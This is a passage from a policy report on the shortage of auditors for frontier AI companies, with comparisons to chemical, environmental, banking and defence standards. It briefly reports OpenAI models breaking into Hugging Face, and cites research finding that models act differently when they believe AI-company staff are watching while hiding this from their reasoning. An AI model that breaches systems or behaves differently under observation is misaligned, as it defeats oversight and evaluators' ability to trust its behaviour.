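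A bill in Massachusetts would require an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. Apollo Research is using six people for four months to answer one group of questions at one company. If each evaluation took that much work, the Accord's six companies would need six teams of six, or about 36 people, working all year round. If separate teams also covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, the total would be about 144, nearly five times METR's entire staff.

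This calculation is rough, and some of the evaluations would surely need fewer people, but it shows why money isn't the main obstacle. At $300,000 each, 144 specialists would cost about $43 million a year, which the six companies could easily afford. It would be much harder to find 144 people who can do the work and don't already work for one of the six. Hiring them from the companies' own safety teams would strengthen the external audit but weaken the internal controls.

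Sending too few people can weaken an investigation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They initially had two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

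AI tools have improved quickly, so future investigators may be able to trust them with more of the reading, which would ease the shortage considerably. But AI models would then be checking whether other AI models are deceptive, and someone would still have to test the models doing the checking.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the team at Anthropic is too small as well. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He compares them with bank examiners, an analogy Anthropic itself has used. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and can rely on decades of experience. Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. He is probably right that they will miss things, but six people with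 broad access can still choose the documents that matter most, which an outsider cannot.

Evaluators also need security staff, because thieves who cannot get into an AI company may try its evaluator instead. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May its systems were probed. METR believes no sensitive information was taken, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An organisation of 30 people can afford one fewer evaluator for each security specialist it hires.

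### No agreed standard to audit against

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but no such rules exist yet for frontier AI. Under the Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company intends its filter to block half of all requests for help with cyberattacks, and it does, the auditor could truthfully report that the filter is operating as intended. The Accord does not require anyone to judge whether blocking half is enough.

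An audit of this kind can reveal that a company broke its own policy, for example by switching the filter off for a month, but not that the policy fails to achieve its purpose. An Illinois law passed in July has the same weakness because, as Irwin reports, its audits measure companies against their own promises.

The companies' controls are supposed to be "robust", but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks which agency or document would determine whether they are. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could turn these into criteria for auditors. Until then, each evaluator largely has to invent its own criteria.

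The lack of criteria makes the shortage of specialists worse, because every audit needs people who can decide for themselves what a good control looks like. Two competent teams could examine the same company and disagree, and the board would have no obvious way to tell which was right. With a detailed standard, an expert could write the checklist and people with less training could do much of the checking, as they do for ISO/IEC 42001.

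Even a detailed standard would leave some problems that nobody can solve yet. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to, and that they tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but it is a problem for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It is also harder to spot in newer models, which no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve it.

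### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

A company that signed the Accord can choose any auditor it likes. Cato considers this an advantage, because a government licence would bring delays and bureaucracy. But companies may look for auditors who are easy to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, fears that the same could happen with AI audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed.

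A common fund would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators depend on companies for access as well as money. Transluce accepts no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Companies have also given METR access and tokens, the units used to measure model use. Neither arrangement gives an evaluator much financial reason to be lenient, but evaluators still have a reason to stay on good terms with companies, because they can't do their work without access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote bills on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

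OpenAI's terms give it several ways to influence an evaluation without changing the conclusions. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on their requests for more access. Apollo Research's evaluators can publish what an OpenAI employee tells them in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who has noticed a cover-up would be unlikely to talk on those terms.

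Employees may already be nervous about talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, colleagues have a new reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. Chiodo thinks such conversations matter more than documents, because an auditor with a million files and nobody to ask about them gets nothing done.

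Evaluators who share an office and socialise with the people they assess may find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls Anthropic's proposal to embed evaluators "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Her demand is hard to combine with Chiodo's, because evaluators who interview staff freely for months will get to know them. Changing the team every year or so, as happens with bank examiners, would help, but it requires more people.

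Evaluators and companies also argue about publication. Reuters reported that before Anthropic reached its agreement with METR, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Companies have a legitimate reason to want some control, since a detailed account of a security hole is useful to thieves. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such delays are common in computer security, but they also keep the public from learning about existing dangers.

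The agreement with METR is more favourable to the evaluator. Anthropic cannot veto findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them. METR has already used its access to write a long report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

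The report is good evidence that an evaluator inside a company can publish alarming findings, but weaker evidence that the evaluator could publish embarrassing ones. Investors may be pleased to hear that a company's research is speeding up, whereas a finding that Anthropic's safeguards had failed would embarrass the company.

### What could keep auditors and companies honest

Evaluators have an incentive to be honest because they have reputations to protect. METR is valuable to Anthropic because outsiders trust it, and it would lose much of that value if one of its reports turned out to be a whitewash. The shortage of evaluators strengthens METR's position, because a company that rejected its terms would have few equally respected evaluators to turn to. This may be one reason METR got better terms from Anthropic than SecureBio did. The incentive is weaker when the auditor is unknown or the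 report stays secret. If the report is never published, outsiders may not discover that the audit was poor until after an accident.

A report to the board can help even if the public never sees it. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access to the same committee. Directors who have read a warning can't later say they didn't know about it, so ignoring it is riskier for them. But directors need time and some technical knowledge to use such a report. The Accord requires the committee to be independent but doesn't require its members to understand AI.

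The Federal Trade Commission could also use its power to act against deceptive claims when a company breaks a promise under the Accord. Cato sees this power as the government's way of enforcing a voluntary agreement. It would work best for the clearest promises, such as having an external auditor on 1 January 2027, because anybody can see whether a company has missed that deadline. A case about whether a company's controls were "robust" would be much harder to win, and a company that only promised to "aim" for a board meeting could say that it had tried. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-leads the task force that agreed the dates with the companies, so he knows the promises well but might hesitate to sue the administration's partners.

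Cato also raises the unanswered question of whether a good audit would protect a company from government action. If it did, companies would value audits more and find lenient auditors more attractive.

### Levels of assurance and the accreditation of auditors

"Independently audited" can currently mean six days on site, a review of one chapter, or months of access to internal systems. Anthropic is developing three tiers to distinguish these arrangements. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

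AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, has proposed four levels of assurance that would apply to any company. The lowest is close to the limited outside testing companies already arrange, and the highest would be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. Levels like these would help ration specialists' time. A minor update to an old model might need only a few days of tests through the interface customers use, while a model with new and dangerous abilities would justify months of work with access to its internals. The levels would also make it harder for a company to pass off a brief test as a full audit.

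Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI according to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for such work. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to let evaluators control their own reports and to give them the same access as the companies' safety staff. The letter also asked evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI's current arrangements would not meet the request for equal access.

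Disclosure is useful, but the rules for certifiers are stricter. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not advise a client on managing AI and then certify the result, so an organisation that worked as Goodfire does at OpenAI could not also certify OpenAI. A certifier must also refuse to begin an audit if the client withholds too much confidential material for it to be done properly. OpenAI's evaluators can proceed in that situation and explain in their reports what they could not see. That is reasonable for a first trial, because a partial evaluation is better than none, but readers will learn what was missed only if they read the list of limitations.

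National accreditation bodies check certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006, but there is no equivalent yet for frontier evaluators. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on evaluators. One sets standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a register of evaluators. A group of experts was due to advise him in November on what should count as an adequate audit.

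Accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors, but strict entry rules could leave almost nobody to do the work. If California required three previous audits of frontier companies, only a few people in the world might qualify. If it barred everyone who had worked for a frontier developer, it would exclude many of the most knowledgeable candidates, including Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. A waiting period before former employees can audit their old company would exclude fewer of these candidates.

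For the first two years, California could also copy ISO's temporary exception and accept experience from a related field, such as testing companies' defences against hackers. That would bring in more people, but they could easily make the mistake Savini saw in companies and look only for security risks. Their teams would need a biologist or a specialist in model behaviour, and there are few of either.

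## What happened in other fields when standards were adopted faster than they could be applied?

Other industries have also adopted standards before they could apply or check them. Researchers have studied chemical companies, factories and bank regulators long enough to see the results, and government investigators have examined American defence contractors.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association launched a code called Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

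Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a programme to use less office paper could have met this requirement. Each year the company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members who ignored the code but had never done so.

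King and Lenox wanted to know whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, so they had data from before and after the code began. They used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that level.

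The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that stayed out. After 1990 they also improved more slowly, relative to their sectors, than non-members did. The second result is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but this test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

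Comparing the years before and after 1990 gives clearer evidence. After the code began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. This difference remained significant with controls for lasting differences between firms.

Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. They may also have made progress on preventing accidents, which the data did not measure. Or the code may have led regulators and campaigners to concentrate on companies that had not signed, and that pressure would have made those companies improve. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but none of this is evidence that signing the code made a company cleaner.

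A shortage of money or staff probably doesn't explain the members' poor results, because large companies were more likely to join. The programme lacked someone with the knowledge and authority to challenge a member's report. Antitrust law was part of the problem, since it often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. The AI companies planning a standards authority could face the same limit.

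King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body through which American nuclear companies regulate themselves. The institute twice gave the federal nuclear regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They cite an earlier study in which Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But it had fewer members than the chemical association, and regulation had reduced competition among nuclear companies. AI companies compete fiercely, so they might be less willing to report each other to a regulator.

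By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He is describing the influence of his own work, but the order of events supports him. Members reported progress to their own association for about ten years, and the reforms came after outsiders had measured the results.

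### ISO 14001 in the statistics

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that adopts it has to review its environmental effects, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems, but the standard sets no limit on pollution. The main difference from Responsible Care in its early years is that ISO strongly encourages organisations to get audited and certified by an outsider.

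Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied whether certified facilities obeyed the law better. Their sample contained 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air rules, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as breaking the rules.

Simply comparing certified and uncertified factories could mislead, because factories choose whether to seek a certificate. Those with clean records have little to gain from one, and those constantly in violation may not think it worth the effort. Potoski and Prakash found that factories with middling records were the most likely to join. To correct the comparison, the researchers estimated how likely each factory was to seek certification, given its past violations, inspections, size, emissions and neighbourhood.

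After correcting for why factories seek certificates, the paper estimates that certification reduced the time a factory spent in violation by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. Without the correction, certified factories were in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of only four days. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on whether the correction is right. The averages are also slightly inconsistent, because the paper gives 11.4% as the figure for the whole sample too, and 96% of the sample had no certificate. Still, certification also reduced violations in several other versions of the model, so it probably had some benefit, though the size of that benefit is doubtful.

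Setting up the standard's system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, and an official at the Environmental Protection Agency put the full cost for large facilities at about $1 million. Potoski and Prakash suggest that writing down every legal duty helps factories that broke the rules out of ignorance, and that yearly audits make it harder to neglect those duties on purpose. The regulators and plant managers they interviewed repeatedly mentioned the audits as a safeguard, but the two researchers had no direct evidence of which part of the standard improved compliance.

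In their follow-up book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski report that certified facilities also polluted less on average. They do not argue that ISO 14001 could replace regulation. All the factories in the 2005 study already faced inspectors who could fine them, and the standard might have achieved less without that threat.

### ISO 14001 inside nine factories

Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine Canadian plants that had been certified for at least two years and found much less favorable results. He and his colleagues toured the plants, collected their environmental data and interviewed 82 people, including 30 employees and 21 environmental specialists.

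Nearly 60% of the people interviewed thought the standard had improved environmental performance, but few could give a convincing example. Boiral found no conclusive improvement attributable to certification in the plants' main pollution measurements. At an aluminium plant, releases of fluorides and dust per tonne of metal fell in the years before certification and rose after it. At a bus factory, staff credited the standard with reducing spills and waste, but these fell because the factory was making fewer buses.

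About 80% of interviewees could not describe their plant's environmental policy even in outline. One environmental manager could not remember the plant's objectives himself, though he questioned colleagues about them during internal audits. Many employees first read the procedures shortly before an audit. At one plant, staff trained for the standard two or three days before the auditors arrived. Another employee said that colleagues preparing for an inspection "spend whole nights preparing the documents".

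Boiral sorted the plants by how much outside pressure, mostly from their head offices, they faced to keep the certificate and by how involved their staff were.

| Plants | Outside pressure | Staff involvement | What they did with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, mining, two pulp and paper mills | High | Low | Prepared for audits and changed little in between |
| Buses, car parts | Low | Low | Almost gave up on it when money ran short |
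| Lumber, one pulp and paper mill | High | High | Used it to train and consult employees |
| Magnesium | Low | High | Wrote down practices that already worked |

The bus and car parts factories were short of staff and money. Both had responded well when their head offices first asked for certification, but then ran into economic trouble and cut the resources for the standard. At the car parts factory, staff had to concentrate on production again, and the environmental committee had not met for more than a year. A certificate would not have shown that these factories had lost the capacity to run the system.

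The four plants in the first row had enough people to document the system and pass the audits, but they lacked internal support because managers wrote the procedures and employees saw them as someone else's paperwork. More money would probably have improved only the documents.

The magnesium plant fits the theory of absorptive capacity well. It had been reducing pollution since the early 1990s and had cut its main water discharges by about 98% in ten years, saving about $1 million a year. ISO 14001 gave it a neater way to record this work. The lumber mill is the better example of a standard that built capacity. Its environmental practices were underdeveloped before certification. Programmes it introduced with the standard cut its use of chemical products by 73% and its water treatment costs by about half, though its main environmental problems showed no clear improvement.

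Outside audits did not prevent ceremonial adoption, since all nine plants had passed them. An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees a plant that has prepared for the visit. The audits at least forced people to open the procedures occasionally, and some of the environmental specialists said the certificate helped them get money and attention from senior managers.

Boiral's results are partly compatible with Potoski and Prakash's. Factories can break clean air rules by neglecting the procedures in their permits, and a system that improves record-keeping could reduce such violations without reducing emissions. But this doesn't explain Prakash and Potoski's later finding of lower pollution. Boiral had no uncertified plants for comparison, so he could not tell whether his nine would have done worse without the standard. Nine plants are also too few to establish an average, but they show that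 an average can conceal large differences between certified plants. One had nearly abandoned its system, while other companies regarded another as a model.

### The Basel banking standards

The history of the Basel standards is the closest parallel for AI regulators. These standards set out how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses. A committee of regulators from the world's largest financial centres writes them, and other countries have no formal obligation to follow them.

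Basel I, the first version of the international standards for bank capital, dates from 1988 and was 30 pages long. Basel II, agreed in 2004, had more than 300 pages, and Basel III, written after the 2008 financial crisis, had more than 600. The most demanding part of Basel II lets a bank use its own model to calculate its risks and thus the capital it must hold. The regulator then needs people who can tell whether the model is sound, and the authority to forbid its use. A regulator of frontier AI has a similar job when a developer designs and runs its own safety tests.

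*The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) used surveys of 100 countries and territories outside the Basel Committee to measure how much of the committee's standards they had adopted. By 2015, 71 had put at least one part of Basel II into their rules, but the average across all 100 was only 3.5 of its ten parts, and 1.3 of the eight parts of Basel III. Only 19 allowed banks to use their own risk models, a number that had not risen since 2010. The regulators reported their own progress, and those that had made some were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower.

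In a separate survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, regulators in poorer countries named a shortage of skilled staff as their biggest difficulty. Jones and Zeitz, however, found no link between the number of supervisors per bank and how much of Basel a country adopted. They suspect that the data are poor, because countries seem to have counted supervisors differently. China reported 16,546 and New Zealand seven. A headcount also doesn't measure skill. Countries with a higher score for the general quality of their regulation did adopt more of Basel II, and were more likely to let banks use their own models.

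The size of a country's financial sector was the most reliable predictor of Basel II adoption. Countries with at least one domestic bank operating abroad also tended to adopt about one more part of the standard. Such banks benefit when foreign regulators trust their home country's rules. A senior official at India's central bank, whom Jones and Zeitz quote, warned that any departure from global standards would hurt the country's banks "both by way of reputation and also in actual practice".

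In *Mind the Gap*, Beck, Jones and Knaack argue that regulators in developing countries adopt international banking standards partly because they worry about reputation and competition, even though copying the standards unchanged involves substantial costs and risks. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, edited by Jones, finds the same incentives in a study of 11 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

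International organisations gave inconsistent advice. In 2011 the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board advised countries with few supervisors and little international banking to get the basic principles of supervision right first. But *Basel standards and developing countries*, a summary of research from Oxford, reports that the IMF and the World Bank also encouraged regulators in such countries to adopt Basel II and III, sometimes by recommending it explicitly.

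What harm followed is less clear, because Jones and Zeitz measured which rules countries had adopted, not whether supervisors enforced them or banks became safer. Letting banks use their own models is risky because a bank usually has more experts than its regulator and can adjust the model to its advantage. Even in the committee's member countries, Basel II reduced the capital that the largest banks had to hold by close to 30% in some cases. A regulator with only a handful of specialists would be less able to object.

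Adopting a standard also takes up the time of a regulator's few skilled staff. Basel III contains rules for complicated financial products that barely exist in some of the countries that adopted it. The main dangers in those countries are often different, such as sudden changes in the world economy or banks that set aside too little for bad loans. Supervisors who spend time adapting rules on derivatives have less time for those loans.

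Most regulators seem to have protected themselves by choosing carefully which parts of Basel II to adopt. Experts advised them to strengthen supervision before letting banks use their own models, and of the 19 that let them, only Bahrain and Peru had not adopted Basel II's section on supervision. The capital requirements also caused less trouble than they might have. In a 2011 World Bank survey, only 15% of regulators outside the Basel Committee said that Basel II had significantly changed how much capital their banks held. This was partly because many banks in developing countries already held more than the minimum.

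Ethiopia kept Basel I. Jones and Zeitz attribute this to a lack of staff and money, while the Oxford summary calls it a choice and points to the relative isolation of the country's banks. Both explanations are plausible. It is sensible for a regulator not to adopt a complicated rule that it lacks the staff to apply and has little need for, so keeping Basel I does not by itself make Ethiopia a failure.

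Evidence that adopting Basel built capacity is limited. Countries that had adopted some of Basel II later adopted slightly more of Basel III, but the same countries may simply have been keen both times. In China, supervisors supported the standards as a way to gain independence from politicians, and state-owned banks used Basel II to attract foreign investors and management techniques. Adoption can therefore strengthen a regulator's authority without improving its technical skills. But the number of countries that allowed banks to use their own models stayed flat for five years, so having the rules does not seem to have produced many new experts.

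### Cybersecurity at American defence contractors

The US defence department required contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements, by the end of 2017. Unlike Responsible Care, this was a condition of their contracts. But contractors assessed themselves, and nobody checked most of them. After several years, the department decided that self-assessment was not enough.

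In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently using the required protections, including strong passwords and a second step for logging in. Neither is expensive, so a lack of money explains little of the problem. Smaller contractors may well have lacked a security specialist to set up the harder controls, but they didn't need one to require longer passwords.

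In one later case, a contractor's self-assessment was far too high. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant it had hired put the score at −142. According to the US Justice Department, the company did not correct its score until June 2023, after it had received a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. Without the legal threat, it might have left the false score in place. Prosecutors pursue the worst cases, so most contractors' scores were probably closer to the truth.

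The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they can win certain contracts. The requirements are essentially the same as before, but a company that fails can now lose business. Because tens of thousands of companies handle such information, this moved part of the shortage from the contractors to the assessors. The department began adding this condition to contracts in November 2025 and planned to phase it in over three years, partly to allow time to train enough assessors. By comparison, AI companies have given themselves about four weeks to hire their auditors under the White House Accord.

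### When adoption does harm

Adopting a standard without the capacity to apply it does the most harm when it hides the difference between good and bad performers. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Before Responsible Care, a careless chemical company might have had to explain what it was doing about pollution. Afterwards it could point to its membership, as any other member could. If outsiders cannot measure performance, the worst performers have the strongest reason to join, which may be why members already polluted more than other companies before they joined.

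Harm of this kind is less likely when an organisation says openly how much of a standard it has adopted. A bank regulator that adopts three of Basel II's ten parts does not claim to have adopted the other seven. Companies cannot adopt most AI commitments in part, although they can sign the EU code's three chapters separately. A small developer that could manage incident reporting but not tests for biological weapons risks often has to sign everything or nothing.

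Organizations in these fields did not become able to apply a standard simply because time had passed since they adopted it. The Canadian plants that made good use of ISO 14001 had involved employees in running it, and the car parts factory lost some of its progress when its staff had to return to production. These cases suggest asking an AI company who has worked on a commitment since it signed, and whether those people are still there.

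### How far the comparison holds for AI

The older standards dealt with harms that people could already measure, such as the pounds of arsenic a factory releases or the number of months in which a plant breaks its permit. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required companies to publish their emissions every year, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Severe AI risks are much harder to measure because the tests for them are still under development and the disasters they are meant to prevent have not happened. An AI safety code could have as little effect on its members as Responsible Care seems to have had, and outsiders would not have the data to show it.

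Banking is closer to AI in this respect, because banks also use models to estimate the risk of a loan. But loans go bad every year, so a supervisor can eventually compare a bank's predictions with its losses. Nobody can check a developer's estimate of the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic in this way.

The factories also had the advantage of existing solutions, such as buying a filter or changing the production process to reduce emissions. Some of the safeguards that AI standards call for have not been invented, so outside audits and the threat of fines may achieve less for frontier AI than they did for air pollution. They could stop a company from neglecting a test it knows how to run, but they would not produce a test that works. AI models also change much faster than factories. A chemical plant usually has the same equipment from one yearly audit to the next, whereas an AI developer may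 have replaced its main model several times.

The comparison works better for ordinary uses of AI. A recruitment agency can count how often its ranking tool wrongly rejects older applicants, much as a factory can measure its emissions. The agency's auditor could ask for those numbers as well as the policy, and a researcher could compare certified agencies with uncertified ones. But there is not yet a public register of such errors like the one King and Lenox used for toxic chemicals.

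## Do simpler standards and shared tools make implementation easier?

Some of the Canadian factories might have made more use of a shorter standard in plainer language. Australia has tried this with its AI standard, while companies and other governments have tried to reduce the work of implementing a standard by sharing evidence, forms and software.

### Australia's ten guardrails and six practices

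The Australian government published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024. It had ten "guardrails", or groups of requirements, with 116 numbered items in total. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, an organisation had to adopt all ten to adopt the standard fully.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) uses technical wording deliberately, explaining that it follows international standards so businesses that comply "will also comply with international laws". That was too optimistic, because the guardrails were aligned with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, which are not laws, and the EU's AI Act contains duties that neither covers.

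According to the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), companies with more AI experience liked the standard and compared their own procedures with it, but most of the industry wanted something shorter and more practical that people without technical training could also use. Small and medium-sized companies particularly needed this. Some companies also asked for advice on buying AI systems and labelling AI-generated content. The centre cites a 2025 survey, the Responsible AI Index, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Organisations with 20 to 99 employees had become less confident than the year before.

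In October 2025 the government replaced the standard with the Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six practices and also covers AI developers. Foundations, the version for beginners, is meant for small businesses and charities, while Implementation Practices has the technical detail for specialists. The National AI Centre's *Acknowledgements* credit the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with helping to write Foundations, and report that more than 160 organisations took part in consultations on Implementation Practices.

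The government also published a table that matches every item in the old standard to the new guidance. Most of each guardrail went to these practices:

| 2024 guardrail | 2025 practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability, strategy and training | 1. Decide who is accountable |
| 2. Risk management | 3. Measure and manage risks |
| 3. Data governance and security | 5. Test and monitor |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | 5. Test and monitor |
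| 5. Human control | 1. Decide who is accountable, and 5. Test and monitor |
| 6. Telling people about the use of AI | 4. Share essential information |
| 7. Letting people challenge AI decisions | 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly |
| 8. Sharing information with other companies in the supply chain | 4. Share essential information |
| 9. Keeping records | 4. Share essential information |
| 10. Consulting the people affected | 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly |

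The sixth practice, "Maintain human control", is missing from the right-hand column because the government matched only two old items to it, and neither came from the guardrail on human control.

The National AI Centre says it has kept all the old practices. That seems broadly right, so the specialists' version simplifies less than it appears to. The 21 items under the first guardrail became nine, but five of those nine contain a total of 22 lettered parts. A company that follows them properly will have about as much to do as before.

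The right to challenge a decision and the duty to keep records became harder to find because they no longer have their own headings. A manager who reads only the six titles could miss both. The 2024 standard also told organisations to give staff a way to raise concerns about AI. The government matched this to a process for anyone an AI system might affect. It is less clear that this process is meant for an employee who thinks a ranking tool is unfair to job applicants, since she is not an applicant herself.

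The matching table also contains mistakes. It pairs the old item on training needs with a new one about responsibilities in the supply chain, although the new guidance has an item on training needs one section later. Other entries refer to sections that don't exist. A company that had already implemented the 2024 standard would therefore have to check the matches itself.

The real simplification is in Foundations and its tools. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) offers templates for an AI policy and a register of AI systems, and a screening tool for deciding how closely to supervise each system. These mainly address a shortage of knowledge. A recruitment agency that has never made a register can start filling in the template right away, without paying a consultant to design one.

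The specialists' version has 12 yes-or-no questions for judging risk. The agency can answer some of them about its ranking tool in a few minutes, such as whether the system's output can have a legal or significant effect on someone and whether it makes decisions without meaningful human oversight. Another question is whether the data fail to represent the people the system makes decisions about. To answer that, the agency would need to know what data its supplier used, and a template can't provide that information.

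There seem to be no published figures on how many organisations use the new guidance. The Responsible AI Index came out two months before the guidance, and the Australian survey of small businesses measured safeguards in general. The government could count template downloads, but a better test would be to contact some of the people who downloaded them six months later and ask to see the register.

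A single shorter standard also leaves companies with many others to choose from. In *Harmonizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025) combined more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into one framework. They argue that many organisations lack the time and expertise to work through the guidance. The reports average about 135 practices each, which makes this claim plausible. A combined framework saves a company most of the reading, but the company still has to carry out the practices.

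### How the Appia Foundation is meant to work

Companies could also share the work of assessment. The Appia Foundation is writing specifications for this purpose. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards projects, launched Appia on 17 June (Linux Foundation, 2026). Appia's 13 founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens, along with the certification company Nemko and the insurer Armilla AI.

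The specifications have two layers. The Requirements and Guidance layer covers what an AI system or the company behind it must do, and the Assessment Enablement layer covers how an assessor checks whether they do it. For example, the first might require the supplier of a ranking tool to control bias, and the second might specify which groups to compare and what records to keep. Such criteria would address the lack of assessment procedures that Agarwal and Nene described.

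Most AI products pass through several companies. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* describes a recruitment tool in which one company makes the language model, a second adapts it for judging applicants, a third connects it to the employer's software, and the employer's staff choose the settings. If a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, it is not obvious which of them has to give it. Nemko Digital (2026) says the specifications will therefore identify which part is being examined, who is responsible for it, and what counts as good enough.

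Each company then has to show only that its own part meets the criteria. Once the model maker has shown that the model meets the relevant criteria, companies that build on it can rely on that evidence instead of assessing the model again, which Appia calls "evidence pass-through". They remain responsible for how they use the model. The Appia Foundation stresses that meeting its specifications is a technical result and does not by itself mean that a company complies with the law.

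Suppose, using invented figures, that one company makes a model and 100 deployers build recruitment tools on it. A full assessment of the model takes 300 hours, and assessing one deployer's own use of it takes another 100. A deployer that can use the model maker's evidence instead of repeating the full assessment saves 290 hours, because reading the evidence and checking that it applies takes ten.

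| | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of the model | 101 | 1 |
| Assessments of deployers' own uses | 100 | 100 |
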